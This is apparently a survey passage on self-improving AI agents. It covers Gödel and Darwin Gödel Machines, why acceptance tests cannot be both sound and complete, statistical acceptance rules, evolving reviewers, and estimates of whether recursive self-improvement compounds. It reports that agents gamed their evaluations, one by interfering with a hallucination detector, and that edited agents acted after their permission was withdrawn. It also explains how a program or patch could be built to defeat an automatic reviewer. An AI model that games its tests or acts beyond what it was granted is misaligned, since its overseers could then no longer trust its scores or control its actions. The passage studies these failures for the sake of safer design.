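| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% | Liu and colleagues |
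| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | Polyglot, all 225 | 14.2% | 30.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Fast tree search with a judge | o3-mini | Polyglot, all 225 | 14.2% | 35.1% | Fu and colleagues |
| HGM | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Polyglot, all 225 | 20.0% | 30.5% | Fu and colleagues |
| HGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, about 60 | 50.8% | 77.9% | Liu and colleagues |
| Scoring edits first | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, 145 not used in the search | 57.4% | 65.2% | Darzi and colleagues |

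The underlying model affects scores more than the search method does. Liu and colleagues' starting agent scored 68.3% on SWE-bench, well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score. HGM scored 30.5% and 77.9% on Polyglot using the same search method with different models, starting agents and tasks.

Gains are also hard to compare, because they depend on where an agent starts. An agent that starts at 20% because it has to rewrite a whole file to change a line can gain a lot from one obvious tool, while one already at 68% has fewer easy mistakes left to fix. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain and the Mendel Gödel Machine's 10-point gain therefore don't show which is better at improving agents.

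The studies also use different tasks. Researchers often test on a subset to limit cost, and in a subset of 60, each task is worth 1.7 percentage points. Some scores come from tasks that also guided the search, but Darzi and colleagues kept the two sets separate. Fu and colleagues made 20 to 30 edits in a search, Zhang and colleagues made 80, and Darzi and colleagues made more than 100, counting practice edits. The amount of testing per edit also varies.

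Comparisons that use the same model and tasks usually show much smaller differences. On Polyglot with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the methods listed by Fu and colleagues score between 25.1% and 32.0%. Darzi and colleagues' formula beat HGM's rule by 0.1 to 2.7 points in the four settings they tested. The Mendel Gödel Machine's 15-point lead over HGM on Polyglot is an exception, and is the result that most needs to be repeated with more runs.

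## How far testing can replace proof

A benchmark run always ends with a score, whereas a search for a proof may never end. But Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic test can always give an answer and always be right, provided the programs under test can run for any length of time. An agent can also get a good benchmark score by luck or by exploiting the test.

### A program that is good only if rejected

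Moser and colleagues call an acceptance test sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. They show that no test that always stops can be both sound and complete. Their proof uses a simple measure of success in which a program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

Let $V$ be an acceptance test, where $V(p,q) = 1$ means that program $q$ may replace program $p$. Suppose the current program $p$ prints 0 and therefore scores 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem a program can use its own source code, so some program $q$ runs the test on itself and then makes the verdict wrong:

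$$\varphi_q(0) = 1 - V(p,q).$$

Here $\varphi_q(0)$ is what $q$ prints on input 0. If the test accepts $q$, $q$ prints 0 and is no improvement, so the test isn't sound. If the test rejects $q$, $q$ prints 1 and would have been an improvement, so the test isn't complete.

For a fixed $p$ this is close to Rice's theorem, but the proof also constructs the program that defeats the test. A coding agent might similarly construct a patch that defeats an automatic reviewer if it could check in advance which patches the reviewer would approve. A better measure of success doesn't help, because the argument works for any measure that depends only on what a program does and gives at least one program a higher score than another.

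A system might only need to find one improvement whenever its list of proposals contains one, rather than judge every proposal. This is also impossible in general, even if the search can read the code that generates the list. Suppose the first proposal is a program that runs the search and prints 0 if the search picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and all the other proposals are copies of $p$. If the search picks the first proposal, that program is not an improvement. Otherwise, it is the only improvement, and the search has missed it.

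Random choices don't help either. Suppose a test tosses coins, always stops and is wrong at most a third of the time on any pair of programs. For each pair there are only finitely many sequences of tosses, so an ordinary program could work through them all and give the more probable verdict. That program would never be wrong, which is impossible. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to construct $q$, but $q$ still exists, and every acceptance or rejection reveals something about the test. The theorems don't apply to a test that consults a person, but the person may still judge wrongly.

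The Gödel machine avoids the contradiction because it doesn't have to reach a verdict. If its axioms are true, it can't prove that $q$ is an improvement, since it would then accept $q$ and $q$ would print 0. So it keeps searching, and $q$, which is waiting for the result, never prints anything. If the machine stopped after a fixed time and counted that as a rejection, $q$ would print 1 and the machine would have missed an improvement.

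The Gödel machine misses some improvements even if it searches forever. To prove that a program improves on one that scores 0, it has to prove that the old program will never print 1, and for some programs no such proof exists. Moser and colleagues conclude that a test based on any fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many improvements. The Gödel machine is therefore incomplete, though it is sound as long as its axioms are.

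### What time limits restore, and what they hide

All these failures depend on programs that can run for any length of time. Suppose instead that a program scores only if it prints 1 within $T$ steps, and that the search covers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each. The search can then run every proposal and return the first that beats the current program. It always stops, it returns only proposals that beat the current program under the time limit, and it finds one if any exists among those it covers. The program $q$ no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the whole search within its own $T$ steps, and the search takes longer than that.

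These guarantees cover only the score under the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score while the program gets worse. With ten tasks, the series runs as follows:

| Updates so far | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

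Each update speeds up one task and ruins performance on another that the program was solving too slowly for the test to detect. None of these programs needs any information about the acceptance test.

Losing the slow answers doesn't matter if users need every answer within the time limit. But benchmark designers often set time limits to save money, and in that case an occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

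### The best of eighty equal candidates

A benchmark also contains only a sample of the tasks an agent might face. Suppose a search produces 80 candidates, as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and each would solve exactly half of all possible tasks. The search scores each candidate independently on 60 tasks. On average they solve 30, but the best will solve about 39, or 65%. If the original agent also solves half of all tasks, the search appears to have gained 15 percentage points although none of its edits helped.

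In practice, candidates often take the same tasks and share most of their code, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and the effect is smaller. A similar effect still appears in real searches. When Fu and colleagues ran their search with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the best agent improved from 16% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 20.0% to 31.1% on the full benchmark, about half the gain.

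Retesting the winner on 60 fresh tasks would correct the error, since its expected score on them is 50%. Doing this once at the end takes only 60 more tasks, but by then the search may have built many later edits on one that scored well by luck. Testing each of the 80 candidates on its own 60 fresh tasks would take 4,800 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

The Bonferroni correction makes the threshold stricter without requiring extra tasks, by dividing the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of accepting any of the 80 useless candidates below 5%, the search would accept only candidates that solve at least 43 of the 60 tasks. But an agent that truly solves 60% of all tasks would reach 43 only about 4% of the time. Detecting such an agent four times out of five would take about 400 tasks per candidate.

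### Acceptance rules that allow for luck

Wu and colleagues proposed replacing the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate that limits the chance of ever accepting a useless change during a run. Each test uses up part of a fixed allowance for error. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) limits the chance of error separately for each change, using a betting game with a starting stake of 1. Each task that only the new agent solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, each task that only the old agent solves multiplies it by 0.5, and other tasks leave it unchanged. The system accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row for the new agent, or ten wins and one early loss.

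If the new agent is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the system checks. With ordinary significance tests, repeated checking produces more false positives. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes a simulation in which researchers checked their data up to 100 times, stopped at the first significant result, and got false positives in 37.6% of studies instead of 5%. A test that allows stopping at any time is somewhat less likely to detect real gains.

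ZayxShawn tested the betting rule on small language models that edited their own prompts, using 40 test tasks. In runs where no large improvement was available, a greedy rule that kept every change with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were useless or harmful. The betting rule accepted almost none. In another experiment, where a modest improvement was available, the betting rule's caution limited its gain to 14 points, compared with 18 for the greedy rule.

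The 5% limit applies to each change, not to the whole run, so a run that tests 80 useless changes could still accept four on average. The limit also doesn't fully account for a proposer that learns from earlier results on the same tasks.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, address this by telling the proposer only whether each change was accepted, never its score. The proposer can then learn about the test tasks only through the sequence of decisions, so the method divides its allowance for error among all the sequences that could have occurred. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison receives

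$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowed chance of any false acceptance in the entire run. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 8$, a candidate in the first round gets about 0.0016. By round 100, after three accepted changes, the figure is about $4 \times 10^{-16}$. The method therefore accepts large gains early on and becomes very demanding later.

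The researchers compared this method, called REUSE, with other rules on a task where a language model adjusts a program that classifies types of forest. Each run had 200 rounds of eight candidates, and the table gives results for 30 runs per rule. They measured true gains on 50,000 separate examples.

| Rule | Gain with 2,000 test examples | False acceptances in 30 runs | Gain with 10,000 test examples | False acceptances in 30 runs |
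|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best-scoring candidate | 7.04 points | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| Parent selection as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.89 | 34 | 4.03 | 18 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

With 2,000 examples, the Bonferroni correction lost two thirds of the possible gain, while REUSE lost almost none. Taking the best score did as well as REUSE in the end despite 75 false acceptances, so accepting useless changes apparently did little lasting harm here. Strict rules matter more when a single bad change could be dangerous or hard to undo.

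They also need many tests. Fu and colleagues paid 12 cents per task on Polyglot. At that price, testing 1,600 coding agents on 2,000 tasks each would cost $384,000. Polyglot also has only 225 tasks.

A weaker guarantee lets more changes through. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, so one bad update in twenty may be tolerable. In their experiments on question answering and programming, this share was 45.59% under the greedy rule and 2.78% under theirs, which also achieved the highest average final gain. The guarantee assumes that someone has set an upper limit on how much reusing the tasks inflates a bad candidate's score, and it fails if that limit is too low.

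### Higher scores without better work

Larger samples don't help when an agent has found a way to score well without doing the task. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to reduce hallucinations, the false claims a language model makes. One agent improved its score by interfering with the method for detecting hallucinations, without solving the underlying problem. A heuristic in EURISKO had exploited that program's scoring system in much the same way four decades earlier, by crediting itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

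Such an agent would pass a statistical acceptance rule with high confidence, because it scores higher on every new sample. Zhang and colleagues say they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, which they ran in sandboxes with time limits while recording every change. They also warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could make unwanted behaviour worse from one generation to the next.

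### When the reviewer evolves too

One response is to improve the test along with the agent. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* for tasks such as writing scientific papers, whose results no benchmark can score directly. The name comes from the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one fixed AI reviewer judges all the writers, while other reviewers evolve alongside them. At the end, a new reviewer replaces the fixed one only if it does better on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. The human decisions thus serve as the standard for accepting a new reviewer, just as the Gödel machine's old utility function is the standard for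 accepting a new utility function.

This protection depends on accurate measurement. If every reviewer's measured score is within two points of its true score on the fixed cases, a replacement could still be up to four points worse than the reviewer before it.

A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writers' papers, compared with 21.8% of papers by writers from a search with a fixed reviewer. No human reviewers read the papers, and the AI reviewers disagreed widely: their acceptance rates for papers by the same baseline writer ranged from 1% to 64%. The experiment therefore shows that the writers got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not whether their papers were better.

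The reviewer evolved under a fixed criterion was also 1.42 to 1.91 times as likely to accept AI-generated papers as human ones. Iacob and colleagues tried to counter this leniency by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-generated papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. But similar rates are fair only if the two kinds of paper are similarly good, and nobody checked whether they were.

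Programming offers firmer evidence, since executable tests can measure the result. On the DeepSWE benchmark, an agent from the search with an evolving code reviewer solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the search without one. The reviewer supplemented the tests.

### Whether safe behaviour survives self-improvement

An agent can also pass an honest test and become unsafe later because the world has changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied agents that need permission for certain actions. The original program checks for permission before every such action. To save money, an edited version stores the answer and checks again only when the user's access token changes. It passes every test. Then the service starts to allow delegated permissions, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token. The edited program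 keeps acting after permission is withdrawn, while the original still works correctly.

New tests reveal the problem, but an archive may keep using the old scores. This kept an unsafe program in use in 22 of 48 runs, even though the archive in each case also contained a correct program. Some of the runs used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own archive functions. The figure doesn't show how common such failures are in practice, because the researchers introduced the change in permissions on purpose and all 22 cases came from runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits.

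When they retested the stored programs and updated the scores, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the original tests. Five of the 48 programs still failed independent tests, three of them by acting without permission. In a related experiment, they retested only the programs chosen for further editing. This did not help the programs in use, and 22 of 72 runs still ended with an unsafe one.

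Rejecting bad edits doesn't ensure safety if the current program is already unsafe. In one experiment, two language models proposed repairs to 42 failed programs, and in 14 cases the acceptance test rejected both the current program and every proposed repair. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while going back to the original program made all 14 safe.

In the main experiment, systems that either tested every program fully or went back to an older one that passed the current tests ended with correct programs and still cut the resources used to run programs by more than 43%, not counting those used for testing.

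The Gödel machine records a time with every observation, so it can't treat an old reading as a current one. An archive that stores a score without recording the tests and rules the score refers to lacks this protection.

### Proving a few properties and testing the rest

A system could require proof for a few important properties and rely on tests for the rest. Moser and colleagues suggest combining bounded tests, checks that may reject good changes but never accept bad ones, and restrictions on the kinds of edits a system may make. They call it an open problem to determine which restrictions restore which guarantees.

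For a coding agent, the proof would have to hold whatever the language model writes, since nobody can predict its output from the scaffold's code. That is feasible for some properties. For instance, if every command has to pass through a short filter, a proof about the filter might show that the agent can never alter the benchmark's files. The proof would cover every command, including those that no test has tried, but it would not rule out an answer that passes the benchmark's tests without solving the problem.

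A proof could also prevent the decline in the ten-task example, if the system accepted only changes proven to keep every correct answer correct. But the system would then reject any update that broke one rare task, even if it fixed a hundred common ones.

In the permissions example, whether a proof would have helped depends on the property proved. A proof that the agent never acts on an outdated token would have remained valid after the service changed, yet the agent would still have acted without permission. Proving instead that the agent asks the service before every protected action would have prevented this, provided the service answered correctly, but the agent could then no longer save money by storing the answers.

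The agent must also be unable to change the filter, or the system must prove that every edit preserves it. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar idea, an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. People would then have to correct any mistake in that part themselves.

Partial proof is therefore most useful for limiting the damage a bad change can do. It helps little in deciding whether a change makes an agent better at programming, because nobody has a formal description of the tasks users will give it. That decision still depends on tests, and a proof that the agent can't tamper with them makes their results more trustworthy.

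## Do improvements to the improver build on each other?

A program that rewrites its own method of improvement might improve faster with every round, or it might soon run out of useful changes. The statistician I. J. Good expected improvement to accelerate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

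As Ren and colleagues point out, Good offered no algorithm. Schmidhuber supplied several, from the evolution of evolutionary methods in 1987 to the Gödel machine in 2003, but he promised less than Good did. For example, the success-story algorithm requires only that a learner earn reward faster after each surviving block of changes. A learner whose reward rate rises by 8, then 4, then 2 and so on passes every test, even though its gains are shrinking toward zero.

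### Four premises

The case for self-modifying agents combines four claims:

1. A fixed learning method limits how good a system can become.
2. The system can find better methods than the one it has.
3. Its acceptance test is reliable enough to recognise them.
4. Each gain makes the next one easier to find.

Good's definition guarantees the second claim, and he took the fourth for granted. Schmidhuber's designs mostly concern the first three.

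The first claim is true of universal search, which never gives a successful program a larger share of the time. But the limit may be too high to matter. *Hyperagents* mentions programs that became superhuman at Go and chess by playing against themselves, even though they could not change their human-designed learning algorithms.

Self-editing agents find better methods, but usually ones that programmers already know. In a side experiment in *Hyperagents*, agents could rewrite the rule for choosing which agent to edit next. They started with random choice, and in every run they reinvented a standard rule that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with a rule designed by people, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Reinventing known methods helps a system that starts with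 worse ones, but it is weak evidence that the system could go beyond what programmers already know.

Besides being open to lucky scores and exploitable tests, the third claim takes a lot of computation to test, because an agent's skill as an improver shows only in the agents it produces. *Hyperagents* measures this skill by letting an agent create up to 50 new agents and recording how much the best of them gains. Measuring 100 candidates this way would mean creating and testing up to 5,000 agents. The hyperagent system instead chooses parents mainly by their task scores, so it favors better improvers only indirectly.

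The fourth claim separates a system that keeps improving from one whose improvement accelerates. In its favour, a better editing tool helps with every later edit, including edits to the tool. Against it, the easiest improvements usually come first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. In reply to Good, it argues that better machines designing better machines need not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find or something else slows the process.

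### A model of the gains

Suppose the first round of self-improvement gains 10 points and each later round gains $r$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ rounds the total is

$$10\,(1 + r + r^2 + \ldots + r^{n-1}).$$

If $r$ is below 1, the total never exceeds $10/(1-r)$.

| $r$ | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
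| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 500.0 | None |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | 11,639 | None |

If each round's gain is either 0.9 or 1.1 times the previous one, a noisy benchmark could hardly distinguish the two cases after three rounds, but the total gains differ by a factor of more than 100 after 50 rounds.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar quantity, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The paper stresses that a system can pass this threshold before its progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can also be rapid below the threshold.

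Progress can be rapid without compounding if each round is shorter than the last. If $r$ is 0.9 but each round takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, the gain per month rises by 12.5% every round. With a first round of one month, progress accelerates for five months and then stops at 100 points, though someone who saw only the first four months would probably predict an explosion.

To estimate $r$, researchers would have to separate how much better the new improver is from how much harder it is to improve the current agent. They could measure the first effect by giving the old and new improvers the same starting agent and budget. If the new improver gains 30% more from the same starting point, but the remaining improvements are only half as large, $r$ is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. Researchers would also need to compare several generations while holding the language model, computing power and human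 help constant. Otherwise, a better model or larger budget could be mistaken for self-improvement.

The value of $r$ also depends on the scale. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 0% to 50%, then 75%, then 87.5%. Each gain is half the previous one, so $r$ is 0.5. But the failure rate also halves each time, so if we measure progress by counting those halvings, each round adds one and $r$ is 1. On any benchmark with a maximum score, gains in percentage points must eventually shrink, whatever happens to the agent's ability to improve itself.

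### An improver that can edit itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure writes the instructions for each edit. *Hyperagents* makes that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the program, including its own code. At first the meta agent is very simple. It receives the location of the code, the earlier test results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The language model and the tests stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

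The researchers ran each method five times on two tasks together. In one, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it had to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on final tests, and higher scores are better.

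| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, initial meta agent makes all the edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did significantly better than the one with a fixed meta agent, so editing the improver helped. It also did better than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, but not by a statistically significant margin. The editable improver may therefore only have replaced the work of adapting the system by hand. On the Polyglot programming benchmark, the hyperagents scored 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, which needed no adapting for it, had scored 30.7%.

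The gains in paper review look larger than they were because the initial agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. Guessing would have been right about half the time. Part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to present an answer.

The meta agents developed ways to record scores across generations, store notes on what had gone wrong and check for predictions skewed toward one answer. One version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After the system detected and corrected this bias, accuracy rose to 63%.

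To test whether such habits carry over, the researchers moved evolved hyperagents to the new task of grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They held each meta agent fixed and let it create new task agents for 50 rounds. The initial meta agent gained nothing in the median run, while the transferred hyperagents gained 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent produced a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent produced a gain of 0.100. Most of the gain therefore came from the procedure for making changes. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing.

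This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can learn a procedure for improvement that also works on tasks other than the ones it learned from. The size of the gain is less informative because the agents again started at 0 due to badly formatted answers. An improver that fixes the format can gain most of those points at once.

A longer experiment tests more directly whether the gains build on each other. The transferred hyperagents continued editing both parts of themselves for 200 rounds of mathematical grading and reached 0.640. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 in the same number of rounds, which was not significantly different. The transferred agents had lost most of the head start that their experience elsewhere had given them. Their 0.640 is also barely above the 0.630 that the transferred meta agents had reached in 50 rounds without editing themselves.

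If that was all the further self-editing could achieve, $r$ was well below 1 by then. But there may have been little left to gain on the task with that language model, since a grader designed by specialists scored 0.670. Starting from that grader, a transferred meta agent raised the score to 0.700, and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark.

The researchers say that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest that the fixed tasks and tests may be responsible. They also counted rounds rather than computation, and an evolved agent may call the language model more often in each round. A rising gain per round would therefore not prove that $r$ was above 1 unless each round used the same amount of computation.

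Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, apply the idea to designing optimisation algorithms. Their hyper agent edits its own instructions and those of a task agent, which then rewrites the algorithm. They report that, from a naive starting point, the system found algorithms that beat the best human-designed ones on three kinds of problem, and that it adapted quickly from one kind to another. These results measure the algorithms the system designs. Measuring $r$ would also require comparing later versions of the hyper agent with earlier ones on the same starting algorithm.

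### Measurements from AI companies

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, on a far larger scale than these experiments. People still choose the goals, train the successor and decide whether to release it, so this is at most recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, not self-modification like the Gödel machine's.

According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce the results of research papers in a benchmark about 20% of the time in 2024, and reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more figures from the report. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When researchers compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, against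 50% for Claude models from 2025.

None of these figures is an estimate of $r$. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different figures for the model's share of the code, but both report that human code review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code takes 60% of a project's time and review takes 40%, writing ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 2.2. Doubling the writing speed again adds only 7%.

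According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes three futures and places itself in the one where efficiency keeps rising and people still control the direction. In another, AI systems achieve full recursive self-improvement.

### An estimate of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, without any growth in staff or computing power. They follow an improvement around a loop. More efficient algorithms make a model more capable, the more capable model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. For each link they use an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress is self-sustaining if

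$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first factor is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They estimate that both triple every year, which makes this factor 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The last factor, how much capability rises with efficiency, is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score.

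The middle factor, the response of research effort to capability, has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff said the model made them about four times as productive. Their baseline is early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over that period, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, even though they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

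The product of the three factors is about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues do not use the gain-ratio model, but this product has the same role in their equations as $r$. An improvement in algorithms leads to a second one 0.56 times as large, then a third 0.32 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. If these estimates are right, AI already adds a good deal to AI progress, but not enough to make it self-sustaining.

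The answer depends heavily on two uncertain inputs. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. And one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use in their calculation, puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. Entering these figures in their formula, with everything else unchanged, gives the following values of $r$:

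| Productivity gain over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The combination of the two highest figures gives a value above 1, which probably overstates $r$. Employees tend to overrate their gains, and their labour is only part of research, which also needs computing power for experiments. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower every number in the table. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months.

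But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising. By their formula, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, had made its research 15% more productive.

They ask the companies for data that would narrow this range, such as spending on staff, experiments and running models for research. The best direct measurement would be a randomised trial that gives some researchers a more capable model and compares their progress with that of the others.

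### What would follow for forecasts

AI could come to do all AI research without causing an intelligence explosion, if improvements became harder to find with each successor. Cunningham and colleagues quote Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. They also cite an August 2025 METR study, which asked instead about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency. The median forecast probability of this acceleration by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records.

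If $r$ stays below 1, progress slows once companies stop adding staff and computing power. We can then learn little about self-improvement from their recent pace, because the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A forecaster would have to predict how long that growth can last, given the limits on electricity, money and public tolerance of data centres.

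If $r$ rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

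Progress might also accelerate in AI research and nowhere else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the common inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. He argues that a system can't become good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that the only source is slow contact with the real world. This doubt is reasonable for medicine or politics, where finding out whether an idea works can take years, but less convincing for mathematics and programming, which offer a nearly endless supply of problems that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but say it could spread, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

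The Gödel machine's optimality theorem doesn't determine whether improvements build on each other, because it compares making one rewrite with waiting for another and places no requirement on speed. A machine whose rewrites gain 10, 5 and 2.5 points satisfies the theorem. So does one whose rewrites gain 10, 11 and 12.1, or one that needs a million years to find its second proof. The value of $r$ depends on the improvements that remain and how hard they are to find, which researchers have to measure for each system.
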